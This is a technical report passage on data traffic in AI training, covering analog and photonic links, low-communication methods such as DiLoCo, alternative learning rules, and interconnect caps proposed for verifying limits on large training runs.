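Noise adds up quickly in a ring all-reduce over analog links. With 128 devices, a running total crosses 127 links to completion, and the finished sum crosses up to 127 more to reach every device. If each link adds the same amount of independent noise, the last device receives 254 times the noise power of one link. The total therefore loses 4 bits of precision, so links with 8 bits each would deliver a total with 4. An arrangement with fewer links in a row would lose less.

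Converting an analog result to digital prevents later steps from adding to its errors, but it can't repair the errors already there. Some errors still accumulate when a device adds up many partial results. Random errors stay in proportion to the total, but consistent errors grow relative to it. Meyer and colleagues saw this in their largest layer, and running that layer digitally raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6%.

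Backpropagation needs activations from the forward pass, and in a long pipeline the first devices have to store them for seconds. The capacitors that Liu, Gao and colleagues use to store analog values hold their charge for only milliseconds. Light is even harder to store. In one experiment at Harvard, a pulse stayed in an optical fiber for 480 nanoseconds, which takes about 100 meters of fiber. Holding it for one second would take about 200,000 kilometers. Recomputing activations reduces the amount to store, but the device still has to store the values it recomputes them from.

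Equilibrium models could reduce how much the hardware has to store. A known training method calculates their gradients from the final state alone, so the hardware would have to store that state but not the state from each pass around the loop.

**Addresses and error correction.** A network switch reads the address at the front of each packet to decide where to send it, and the receiver uses extra bits to find and correct errors. The receiver can't find or correct errors in an analog value this way, because a slightly wrong brightness looks just like a correct one. The sender can repeat the value and let the receiver average the copies, but each additional bit of precision takes four times as many repetitions.

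Addresses matter less if the route is fixed. Tensor and pipeline parallelism send data between the same devices throughout a run, and an optical switch can connect them without reading any of the data. *LightIN* describes a photonic chip that can be set up either to multiply small matrices or to switch network channels. In mixture-of-experts models, however, each token's destination is known only once the router has chosen its experts.

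After a digital all-reduce, every copy of the model can receive the same bits. If an optical splitter sent an analog total to 128 devices, each would get less than 1% of the light and add its own noise when measuring the signal. The copies would then make slightly different updates and their weights would drift apart, as happens with copies in analog arrays. To avoid this, one device could digitize the total and send the same bits to all the others.

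### Links that stay analog

Some designs send analog signals between arrays or over fiber. LINKAGE, a design by Liu, Gao and colleagues, sends them the shortest distances. The current from one array charges a small capacitor for 10 nanoseconds, a circuit replaces negative values with zero, and the resulting voltage drives the next array. In circuit simulations, the transfer changed the voltage by at most 0.5 millivolts, which is small compared with the roughly 12 millivolts between neighboring levels when 4-bit values are spread over 200 millivolts. A simulated ResNet classified CIFAR-10 images with about 90.7% accuracy, versus 91.5% for the software version.

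LINKAGE was 2.5 to 7 times as energy-efficient as a conventional design because it skipped these conversions and arranged the data in a new way. But it keeps values analog for only two layers at a time. ADCs then convert them so that digital memory can store them and the design can scale to larger networks.

Microsoft plans to extend analog transfer to several centimeters in a computer it has not yet built. The computer would hold 0.1 to 2 billion weights in 50 to 1,000 modules, each about 4 centimeters across and holding up to 4 million weights. Analog electronics would add the modules' partial results and distribute the totals, as an all-reduce does in tensor parallelism. Signals would take half a nanosecond per pass, and differences in delay between modules would have to stay below that. An electrical signal travels roughly 10 centimeters in that time, so the modules would have to be close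 together.

In Netcast, which Sludds and colleagues published in *Science* in 2022, a server read a network's weights from digital memory, encoded them in light, and sent them through a fiber to a small client device. The client modulated the light with its input data, so it never had to store the weights. Its detectors added up the products, and the client digitized the results. In a field trial over 86 kilometers of fiber in the Boston area, the system classified handwritten digits with accuracy of up to 98.8%. Netcast did no training, but in some training runs devices also fetch weights from one another, and those could in principle be sent the same way.

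Harvard's electro-optic link generates the kind of signal such a system would need. *Integrated electro-optic digital-to-analogue link for efficient computing and arbitrary waveform generation* (2025) describes a modulator with four electrodes, each twice as long as the last. Each electrode receives one bit of a 4-bit number and changes the light in proportion to its length. For the binary number 1010, the electrodes worth 8 and 2 are on, and the light takes level 10 on a scale from 0 to 15. The modulator therefore needs no separate digital-to-analog converter. It sends a new 4-bit value every 21.5 picoseconds, a rate of 186 gigabits per second.

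The researchers used it to transmit 100 images of handwritten digits. An ordinary classifier gave the same answer for 95% of the received images as for the originals. With less power, at 0.058 picojoules per bit, 89% matched. More electrodes would add bits, but the researchers say that noise and limited range rule out arbitrarily high precision.

**Summing gradients with light.** A photodetector adds all the light that reaches it, even when the beams have different wavelengths. Meyer and colleagues use this to add nine products inside their chip. The same principle could add gradients from many devices if each device encoded its gradient as the brightness of its own beam and one detector measured the total. With a second set of beams for negative numbers, the result would be the sum that data parallelism needs. Each device would receive only one value per sum, as with the digital switches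 described earlier.

Precision is the main obstacle. The average of 128 gradients, each precise to 8 bits, needs 11 or 12 bits, and the formula gives 68 dB for 11 bits, far more than ordinary optical links need. The devices could instead send their gradients one bit at a time. With 128 devices, the detector would only have to count how many beams were on, from 0 to 128, and digital logic could combine the counts. Each reading would need just over 7 bits of precision and the total could be exact, but the gradients would have to be digital before they were sent. Meyer and colleagues' chip only ran trained models, so applying it to gradients is an extrapolation.

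| Link | Distance | Precision | Scale | Trained a model | Digital inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINKAGE | Between arrays on one chip | 4 bits | Two layers at a time, simulated | No | Both |
| Microsoft's planned modules | Centimeters | 8-bit weights | Up to 2 billion weights, not built | No | Both |
| Netcast | 86 km | Analog brightness | Classifier for handwritten digits | No | Both |
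| Optical summing in Meyer and colleagues' chip | Within one chip | About 2 to 5 bits | Nine products per sum | No | Both |
| Harvard's link | About 100 m of fiber in a storage test | 4 bits | One channel | No | Inputs only |

### Necessity, preference and habit

Digital values come closest to being physically necessary when training has to store them for seconds or keep them identical on many devices. Both tasks call for a signal that circuits can restore to a definite level, and a signal with that property is digital.

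A single hop between two devices does not require conversion to digital, as Netcast and the Harvard link demonstrate. Conversion is still strongly preferable on engineering grounds, because the converters at the edge use very little power and a digital link needs much less light for the same precision.

The present arrangement is partly habit. Lightmatter built its processor to fit standard servers and run software written in PyTorch and TensorFlow, so that customers could keep their existing hardware and software. A company designing a training cluster from scratch could use different connections.

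Frontier training would probably gain most from analog links over short distances. Pipeline traffic is the easiest to keep analog because it goes to a fixed neighbor and involves no sums, but in the Llama run it made up at most about 3% of the values each device received. Tensor parallelism accounted for more than 90%, and its sums stayed within a server. Microsoft's modules would do such sums in analog electronics. If a similar design could train large models, signals might become digital at the edge of a group of chips instead of at the edge of each chip. There is much less reason to expect analog signals between servers, where copies of the model have to agree and data passes through many links and switches.

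## Training methods that exchange less

The earlier counts of values assume that all copies of a model combine their gradients at every step. Developers can combine them less often on their existing digital hardware, which cuts data-parallel traffic by a factor of tens or hundreds. For comparison, an analog core with 8 effective bits would save somewhat less than half of the bits.

### Many local steps between exchanges

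The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), introduced by Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023). All copies of the model start from the same weights, and each trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data. Each copy then subtracts its new weights from its starting weights, and an all-reduce averages these differences. An outer optimizer applies the average to the shared starting weights, and all copies continue from the result. Each copy keeps its own Adam averages, so these are never sent between copies.

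Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 and two copies move it to 0.44 and 0.40. The differences are 0.06 and 0.10, with an average of 0.08. Simple averaging would set the weight to 0.42. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which takes earlier rounds into account. With typical settings, the rule is:

**velocity = 0.9 × old velocity + average difference**

**new weight = old weight − 0.4 × (average difference + 0.9 × velocity)**

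In the first round, the weight falls by 0.061. If the second round gives the same average difference, the weight falls by a further 0.087.

The list of differences has one number per weight, like a list of gradients. Each exchange therefore sends as much data as before, but happens only once every H steps. In the Llama example, H = 500 would cut data-parallel traffic from 2 GB/s per device to an average of 4 MB/s. The 38 GB/s of tensor-parallel traffic inside each copy would remain.

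A developer would probably not run all 128 Llama copies separately, since quality tends to suffer with many copies. The developer could instead form eight groups of 2,048 GPUs and train in the ordinary way within each group. If the groups synchronized at every step, each would have to receive about 1,800 gigabits per second from the others. If they synchronized every 500 steps (H = 500), the average would be 3.7 gigabits per second.

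Douillard, Feng and colleagues tested H = 500 on eight copies of a model with 150 million parameters, after a period of ordinary training. DiLoCo reached a perplexity (a version of the loss, where lower is better) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data parallelism with the same amount of data and computation. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%.

DiLoCo might also suit analog arrays that update their weights in place. It needs only the weights from before and after each round, so a device could read its array once every H steps. Differences between cells and errors in reading and writing weights would still cause problems, as they do when analog copies resynchronize. This is an inference from how the two methods work, because the DiLoCo experiments described here all ran on digital devices.

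### Bursts, delays and the number of copies

Devices may still need fast links even when their average data rate is low. In the H = 500 example, each device receives 12.6 GB per exchange. At 4 MB/s, that takes almost an hour, as long as the 500 steps themselves, and in the original method the devices wait for the exchange to finish.

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated the link speed needed to train a 405-billion-parameter model. To keep devices computing half the time, standard data parallelism needed 126.5 gigabits per second, while DiLoCo with H = 100, which exchanges a hundredth as often, needed 2.0. At the highest utilization considered, they needed 323.8 and 126.5, so DiLoCo reduced the required link speed by only about 60%.

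In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) spread out the traffic by dividing a model into three-layer fragments and synchronizing them at different times. Training continued while a fragment was in transit. They sent the parameter differences in a 4-bit format with one sign bit, three exponent bits and no fraction bits, but added them up in FP32.

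In a test with two copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, the data exchanged over 250 billion tokens fell from 4,418 terabytes to 11, with the same final loss. Four-bit tensor-parallel traffic noticeably raised the loss in the FP4Quant experiment described earlier, so the accumulated change of a hundred steps seems to tolerate coarse rounding much better than activations do.

The parts of the method may depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that when a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with the overlap but without the fragments, training diverged after about 900 steps with H = 100 and about 500 with H = 30.

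More copies also tend to raise the loss. With eight copies and H = 30, Charles and colleagues found a loss 3.9% above standard training at 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% above at 2.4 billion. At 10 billion parameters, two copies did slightly better than standard training and four did slightly worse. The trend with size is encouraging, but frontier models are far larger than any of these. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) still treats the drop in quality when copies merge as the central limitation.

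*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that doesn't require copies to stay in step, mainly so that training can continue when chips fail. A central program collects fragments from whichever copies are ready and sends back the updated weights. Models of up to 9 billion parameters performed about as well as with data parallelism, as did mixture-of-experts models that use up to 3.8 billion parameters per token.

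*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has also used the method between real data centers, training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centers, the required bandwidth fell from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84.

In one experiment, a training run that mixed two generations of Google's TPUs matched the quality of a synchronized run. Both generations are digital, but a copy of the model on analog or photonic hardware could in principle train alongside digital copies if it could load and send weights accurately enough.

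### The largest runs over ordinary networks

Several organizations have used related methods to train models over the internet. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on up to 14 machines across three continents. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 1.1 trillion tokens by up to 20 participants, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs.

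The participants training Covenant-72B exchanged weight differences every 30 steps. Each participant sent only the 64 largest differences from every block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. A block therefore took 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 it would take in FP32. The participant kept the remainder and added most of it to the next round.

Each of the 20 participants contributed about 2 gigabytes per round, so each had to download about 37 gigabytes. Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of computing. They give a download limit of 500 megabits per second, but 37 gigabytes would take ten minutes at that speed. The reported 70 seconds fits 500 megabytes per second much better. Averaged over the round, the download rate was about 0.24 gigabits per second.

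The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6% against 84.3%. Llama 2 was trained on different data and almost twice as many tokens, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much performance is lost by synchronizing rarely. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) says the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024.

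In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes a 100-billion-parameter model split into 16 pipeline stages, each on a single GPU, across five US data centers. A narrow section built into the model between stages shrank the activations 64-fold, from 140.6 megabytes per transfer to 2.2. Changing the model can therefore reduce traffic within a single copy too. But the run covered only 1.1 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the usual amount for a model of this size, and Cruz does not compare the loss with that of standard training.

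| Method or model | Parameters | Copies | Steps between exchanges | Reduction in traffic | Compared with standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 150 million | 8 | 500 | 500 times | Perplexity 15.02 (15.30) |
| Streaming DiLoCo | 1 billion | 2 | 100 | 400 times | Loss 2.45 (2.45) |
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 2 | 30 | Over 100 times | Loss 2.086 (2.090) |
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 4 | 30 | Over 100 times | Loss 2.096 (2.090) |
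| Decoupled DiLoCo | 5 billion | 8 | 24 | About 100 times | 69.8% on text tasks (70.1%) |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 | 30 | 146 times per exchange | No controlled comparison |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 3 | About 10 | 64 times for activations | No comparison |

Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 operations, a hundredth as many as the largest known run in 2024. An Epoch AI analysis, summarized in January by Import AI (2026), put decentralized runs at about a thousandth of the size of frontier runs. Their computing power was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, and at those rates the gap would close in about five years. Epoch AI's *how far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calls decentralized training at frontier scale technically feasible. It considers it unlikely that its developers will gather enough hardware this decade,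 though this obstacle doesn't apply to a company that already owns several large data centers.

### Learning rules for physical hardware

All the methods so far use backpropagation within each copy of the model. Analog and photonic hardware may favor other learning rules, because backpropagation needs stored activations and an accurate backward pass, both of which are difficult without digital circuits. If new hardware used a different learning rule, traffic between devices could depend on the hardware after all.

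**Equilibrium propagation**, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, suits systems that settle into a stable state, like a circuit whose voltages come to rest. The system first settles with only the input applied. A small force then nudges the output toward the correct answer, and the system settles again. Each connection changes according to the activity at its two ends. If the nudge raises one activity from 0.50 to 0.52 and the other from 0.80 to 0.81, their product rises from 0.400 to 0.421, so the connection gets stronger.

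The method needs no separate backward pass, and the hardware only has to store the first settled state. But if the network spans several devices, neighboring devices have to exchange states the whole time the network is settling. Microsoft's optical loop needs about nine passes to settle. A network that took nine passes in each of the two phases would send its states across a boundary 18 times in each direction, whereas backpropagation sends activations across once and gradients back once. Traffic between the devices that share one copy of the model could therefore rise, unless the links carried the analog signals continuously.

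The **forward-forward** algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass on deliberately wrong data. Each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to real data and weakly to wrong data, so no layer sends gradients to the one before. In a pipeline, though, the activations for both kinds of data must cross each boundary between devices. With one wrong example for every real one, this means sending as many values as backpropagation does. In Hinton's tests on small image tasks, the method was slower than backpropagation and generalized somewhat less well.

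**Direct feedback alignment** runs a normal forward pass and calculates the error at the output. It multiplies that error by a fixed random matrix and sends the result directly to every layer. This works because the forward weights adapt until the random feedback becomes useful. The layers can all update at once, without waiting for gradients to pass through the later layers.

If every layer uses the same random projection, each pipeline stage receives one vector per token. This is about as many values as it receives in backpropagation, so the method mainly reduces waiting time. Shorter waits would shorten each step and could raise bandwidth demand.

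| Learning rule | What disappears | What remains inside a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium propagation | Separate backward pass | Repeated exchange of states in both directions |
| Forward-forward | Gradients sent to earlier layers | Activations, sent forward twice |
| Direct feedback alignment | Gradients passed from layer to layer | Activations sent forward, and the error sent to every layer |

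Under all three rules, copies that train on different data still have to combine what they learn. Each rule produces a change for every weight, so each merge takes as much traffic as an exchange of gradients. The copies could merge rarely, as in DiLoCo, but digital devices can do that too.

### Transformers trained with optical feedback

The largest experiments with such a rule on optical hardware use direct feedback alignment. In *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024) rounded each error value to −1, 0 or 1 and displayed the result on an array of tiny mirrors. Laser light reflected from the mirrors passed through a material that scattered it randomly. The scattering multiplied the error values by a random matrix, and a camera recorded the result. GPUs did the rest of the work, including the forward pass and the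 weight updates, so the optical processor's inputs and outputs were both digital.

The researchers trained a Transformer with 1.07 billion parameters on movie dialogue. About 330 million of the parameters received the optical signal directly, while ordinary backpropagation worked inside each block of the model. When all methods used the settings chosen for optical training, digital feedback alignment reached about the same final loss as backpropagation. The optical version learned somewhat more slowly and took about 20 hours, compared with 2 for backpropagation.

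The experiment was much easier than training a normal language model. It used about 1.2 million tokens, while a model of this size would usually be trained on about 20 billion, and the model could see only 24 tokens at a time. The model's text often lacked logical connections between lines, which the researchers attribute mainly to the short context.

Optical training came closer to backpropagation on climate data. A vision Transformer with 134 million parameters predicted surface temperatures about equally well with either method. A simpler network with 1.3 billion parameters did much better with optical training, but its settings had been chosen for optical training and suited backpropagation poorly.

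The optical processor becomes more competitive as networks grow, because it takes no longer to multiply by a larger random matrix. For a simple network with 96 layers of 3,080 neurons, training took 13.09 milliseconds per example with optical feedback and 13.39 with backpropagation. The test used synthetic data and measured only speed.

Averaging copies trained with separate optical processors could also undo some of their learning. Each processor's scattering material contains its own random matrix, and a copy's weights adapt to the matrix it trains with. The copies could share one processor, but sending it their errors and receiving the projections back would add traffic. The researchers didn't test this.

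### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the training devices adjust the weights to make good attempts more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating text. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* notes that this work is easier to run in parallel than pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

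Copies of a model that generate text receive new weights from time to time and send back only text and a little information about it, rather than gradients. At 4 bytes each, 16.8 million tokens, as many as in one Llama batch, take 67 megabytes. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take 810 gigabytes in a 2-byte format. If a copy on 16 GPUs received new weights every ten minutes, each GPU would need an average of 84 MB/s, compared with 2 GB/s for data parallelism in pretraining.

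The devices that update the weights still exchange gradients in the usual way. If they make up a tenth of the cluster, data-parallel traffic averaged over the whole cluster falls to roughly a tenth. *INTELLECT-2*, a reasoning model described in a 2025 report, was trained with this division of work, using globally distributed reinforcement learning. Training was asynchronous, so machines could keep generating text while new weights were being sent.

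The devices running a copy of the model that is generating text still exchange a lot of data relative to the arithmetic they do. A forward pass needs half of the tensor-parallel sums of a full training step but only a third of the arithmetic, so at the same arithmetic speed, the 38 GB/s in the Llama example would become 57 GB/s. In practice, the average is often lower, because devices generating text spend much of their time reading weights from memory and so usually do arithmetic more slowly.

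Analog arrays avoid those reads, but they would need frequent reprogramming if new weights arrived often. Digital adapters like those of Li and colleagues could avoid this reprogramming. If reinforcement learning changed only the adapters, an update for Llama 3.1 8B would be about 84 megabytes instead of 16 gigabytes.

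## Limits on interconnect as a test for large training runs

Copies of a model in training have to exchange gradients, which takes vastly more data than the text a copy receives and sends when it answers users. Interconnect limits use this difference. They allow fast links within a small group of devices, called a pod, but cap or meter the traffic that crosses the pod's boundary. The pod can then serve a large model, but it can't usefully join other pods to train one.

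### From the fixed set to a number

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND proposed an early version, the fixed set, in January 2024. In their working paper, summarized in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, they looked for technical features that could exempt powerful chips from US export controls.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes how a fixed set would work. Each chip could exchange data at high speed only with the other chips in its pod. A root of trust, a secure component on which all the other checks depend, would protect the list of permitted chips. A chip would stop working if it detected altered firmware or an additional chip.

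They also describe an adjustable cap, which lets a regulator raise or lower the number of chips that may connect. Every chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. This is more flexible than a fixed set, but a network switch has information only about its direct neighbors, so it can't easily determine the size of the whole cluster. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting everything that leaves a chip and controlling who receives the keys. With a fixed set, the pod needs a secure way to accept replacements, because chips in large clusters fail regularly.

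O'Gara and colleagues leave the size of the pod and the speed of its outside link as open questions. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had already worked through an example based on Llama 3.1 405B. Their pod has 128 H100s, the number that held one copy of the model in Meta's run. In each 6.2-second step, the pod sends 405 billion gradients and receives as many averages. At 2 bytes each, that is about 131 GB/s in each direction. (They assume a central server that does the adding. A ring all-reduce would need almost twice as much.)

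Serving the model takes far less bandwidth than training it. Meta's figures imply that a pod of 128 GPUs could process about 40,000 tokens of users' text per second. At 17 bits per token, the pod would need 85 KB/s to receive that text, while the gradients need 1.5 million times as much.

Scher and Thiergart then allow for low-communication training. If copies synchronize a hundredth as often and compress what they send a hundredfold, training needs only 13.1 MB/s. They suggest a cap of 125 KB/s (1 megabit per second) in each direction to make even this training about 100 times slower. A single compressed exchange would then take 18 hours.

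The analysis also covers a pipeline whose stages are separate pods. For a model with unusually narrow layers, 5,000 values wide, the cap allows 12.5 tokens per second. Even if the data were compressed another hundredfold, training would run about 2,000 times slower than Meta's.

Under the cap, loading Llama's weights into a pod would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a switch that opens a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. But one full load every 48 hours averages 4.7 MB/s, almost 40 times the cap, so most incoming data could bypass the cap. Restricting training would then depend mainly on the limit on outgoing data. This is feasible because a pod in training must send out updates to the model, while a pod that serves a model only has to receive weights. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*,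 suggest averaging the limit over several days, but an average high enough to allow frequent loading would have the same weakness.

A limit on interconnect doesn't work if the pod has another way to communicate. A hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone would carry about 500 times as much data as the permitted link. To guard against this, Scher and Thiergart propose inspections, security cameras and possibly a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

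### Prototypes in 2026

In April 2026, Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the hardware mechanisms in policy proposals "remain largely unexamined from an engineering perspective". Three months later, Sarbakysh and Moskvin published an experiment on real GPUs in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin used a cluster of two nodes (servers) with two A100s each. A 100-gigabit Ethernet link joined the nodes, and neither node had NVLink. A program on each node reported every 15 seconds how many bytes the node had sent and received. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mostly looked at five-minute averages.

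| Workload | Model | Traffic between nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, and a mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion parameters | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Serving text | Llama 2 70B, with answers of up to 1,024 tokens | About 10 KB/s |
| Generating images | Stable Diffusion XL, 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | Peaks near 700 KB/s |
| Generating video | Wan2.2, clips of about five seconds | Below 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |

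Both training workloads continued the training of existing models. Video needed less communication than images because each clip took so long to compute.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB/s. One ordinary training run of the 8-billion-parameter model exchanged more than 10 terabytes, which would take almost four months at that speed. Their suggested protocol for inspectors gives a range of 1 to 10 megabits per second, or 0.125 to 1.25 MB/s, which includes both their own limit and Scher and Thiergart's figure. They also set an alert for more than 2 GB in an hour. A node that generated images at a constant 700 KB/s would stay under the 1 MB/s limit but trigger the alert, because it would send 2.5 GB an hour.

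Low-communication training moved much less data than ordinary training but still stood out clearly from serving.

The experiment shows that the method works in principle on a very small scale. Four GPUs and small models can't reproduce the mix of parallelism in a real data center, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin had no traffic data from companies that serve models commercially. Their monitor, which they call "trivially spoofable", was ordinary software on the machines it monitored. It covered only the main network card and the PCIe connections inside each node, and sampling every 15 seconds can miss short bursts. They did not test reinforcement learning, or training that changes only small adapters. Loading a model also exceeded the 1 MB/s limit, as Scher and Thiergart had expected. One remedy they suggest is to send all weights through a server that the inspectors trust, which would check the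 weights before passing them on.

Their own estimates imply that 1 MB/s would be too low for a modern rack. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, can be served at up to about 10,000 tokens per second on each GPU. At that speed and 2 bytes per token, a rack of 72 GPUs needs 1.4 MB/s. That is about 17 times what Scher and Thiergart calculated for a pod with almost twice as many GPUs, partly because the hardware is newer and partly because such a model requires less arithmetic per token. The threshold has therefore already risen substantially without any change of compute substrate.

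Other prototypes move the measurement away from the operator's software. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention one by Amodo that uses DPUs, network cards with their own processors, to limit the bandwidth of each tray in a rack. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes copying all the traffic on a link and computing a hash, a short fingerprint that makes later changes to the data detectable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes doing this for every wire that carries information into or out of a data center. An auditor could later demand the original data and compare it with the fingerprints.

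Network taps like these can reveal much more than a byte counter, but they may depend more on the hardware. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes combining taps with rerunning randomly chosen pieces of work to see whether the results match. An analog processor gives a slightly different answer each time, so the comparison would need to tolerate noise, and a cheater might pass off false results as noise. A byte counter avoids this problem because it doesn't compare results.

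### A device ten times as fast

The counter gives the same reading whether the bytes came from digital logic, an analog array or a photonic core. But Scher and Thiergart calculated the cap for H100s. If the pod still had 128 devices, but each was ten times as fast and the links inside the pod kept up, the pod would compute ten times as fast.

| | 128 H100s | 128 devices ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
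| Training step | 6.2 seconds | 0.62 seconds |
| Gradients, each way | 131 GB/s | 1,310 GB/s |
| Low-communication training, each way | 13.1 MB/s | 131 MB/s |
| Text for serving | 85 KB/s | 850 KB/s |

Everything grows tenfold, so the gap between gradients and text stays at 1.5 million. (If the devices had only the H100's NVLink, a step would take about 1.1 seconds, as in the earlier example, and the gradients would need about 740 GB/s.)

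The old cap of 125 KB/s would make low-communication training about 1,000 times slower. But it would also limit the pod to 15% of its full speed when serving text, so its owner would ask for a higher cap.

With the cap raised tenfold, to 1.25 MB/s, training on the faster devices is again about 100 times slower than it would be without a cap, but the protection is much weaker because the run takes far less time. Meta's run took about two months, so a hundredfold slowdown on the same number of H100s means almost 17 years. The faster devices would need about six days without a cap and 20 months with one. That estimate is somewhat pessimistic, since it assumes that 128 copies can synchronize rarely without learning any worse. Still, a government secretly breaking a treaty might wait 20 months, and it certainly wouldn't wait 17 years. A regulator should therefore choose the cap by how long a forbidden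 run would take, not by how much the cap slows it down.

The regulator could instead keep the old cap and shrink the pod to 13 devices, which would have about as much computing power as the 128 H100s and need about as much text. With 80 GB each, 13 devices have just enough memory for the 810 GB of weights needed to serve Llama, but far less than the 6.5 terabytes needed to train it in the usual way.

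This works only if the faster devices also have plenty of memory. The hypothetical analog package from earlier, with 395 million cells, holds so few weights that serving Llama would take at least 1,026 packages. If each were ten times as fast as an H100, the smallest useful pod would have 80 times the computing power of the original pod.

### What fits inside the boundary

A cap on outside traffic has no effect on training that stays within one pod, so the cap works only if a pod has far less computing power than a forbidden run needs. O'Gara and colleagues cite the threshold in US Executive Order 14110 as an example. The order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The table below shows how long a single pod would take to reach that number. It uses Meta's sustained speed for the H100 and the earlier assumption of a quadrillion operations per second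 for Blackwell.

| Pod | Operations per second | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 H100s | 5 × 10^16 | 62 years |
| 128 devices ten times as fast as an H100 | 5 × 10^17 | 6 years |
| 1,152 Blackwell GPUs | 1.2 × 10^18 | 2.8 years |
| 1,026 analog packages ten times as fast as an H100 | 4 × 10^18 | 9 months |
| 1,152 devices ten times as fast as a Blackwell GPU | 1.2 × 10^19 | 100 days |

In the last two rows, an owner could complete the run in under a year without sending any gradients across the boundary. This assumes that the devices can train at all, and nobody has demonstrated training on analog packages at close to this scale.

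Pods of more than a thousand devices are plausible with purely digital chips. According to *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026), copper wiring limits a group of GPUs with very fast links to about one rack, or 72 to 144 GPUs, while optical links could join more than 1,152. Companies have a legitimate reason to want groups this large, because the groups make serving large models more efficient. A rule that defined a pod as all the devices joined by fast links would let a pod's computing power grow about eight- to sixteenfold when optical links replaced copper.

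Petrie and colleagues avoid this by capping cluster size in operations per second. They would set the cap low enough that many clusters of that size together could not feasibly complete a forbidden run, with a margin for algorithms that need less computing.

But somebody then has to establish how fast an unfamiliar device is, and that depends heavily on its substrate. In Gokmen and Vlasov's analog design, an array of 4,096 by 4,096 cells completes a pass in 80 nanoseconds, or about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Each of Meta's H100s sustained about the same rate, and an analog chip might contain many such arrays. It isn't clear that a noisy analog multiplication should count the same as a 16-bit digital one, since noise may make training take more steps to reach the same result. Inspectors could time a standard training task on a sample pod, and they would probably learn more from this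 than from a data sheet, but they would have to repeat the test for each new type of device.

### If the signals are analog

A byte counter can't measure traffic on an analog link, but an inspector could estimate how much information the link carries from its pulse rate and effective bits. Harvard's 4-bit link carries about 186,000 times as much as Scher and Thiergart's cap allows, so the estimate would hardly need to be precise. The rule could require every connection across the boundary to go through an approved digital network card and treat any other fiber as a violation. This would be a small burden on developers if the boundary runs between servers, where they already have good reasons to use digital signals.

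Analog signals inside the pod do not affect a limit enforced at its boundary. But they would be a problem for the adjustable cap, in which chips authenticate one another and encrypt what they send, because standard encryption works on digital data.

Even ordinary optical links are hard to inspect in detail. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) lists open questions about tapping a link by splitting off some of its light. The remaining signal may need amplification, and the data on one connection may be spread over several lanes of fiber. A cap on interconnect is less demanding than a tap because it doesn't require copying all the traffic.

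### Will links last as a point of control?

Links are a useful test mainly because copies of a model must combine what they learn, whatever hardware they run on. Few other signs of a training run are as dependable. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers detecting undeclared computing by its electricity use. But if the estimate for Microsoft's planned optical computer is right, it would do almost 90 times as many operations per watt as an H200, so a power threshold chosen for GPUs would miss it. Copies of a model running on such computers would still have to exchange gradients over the links.

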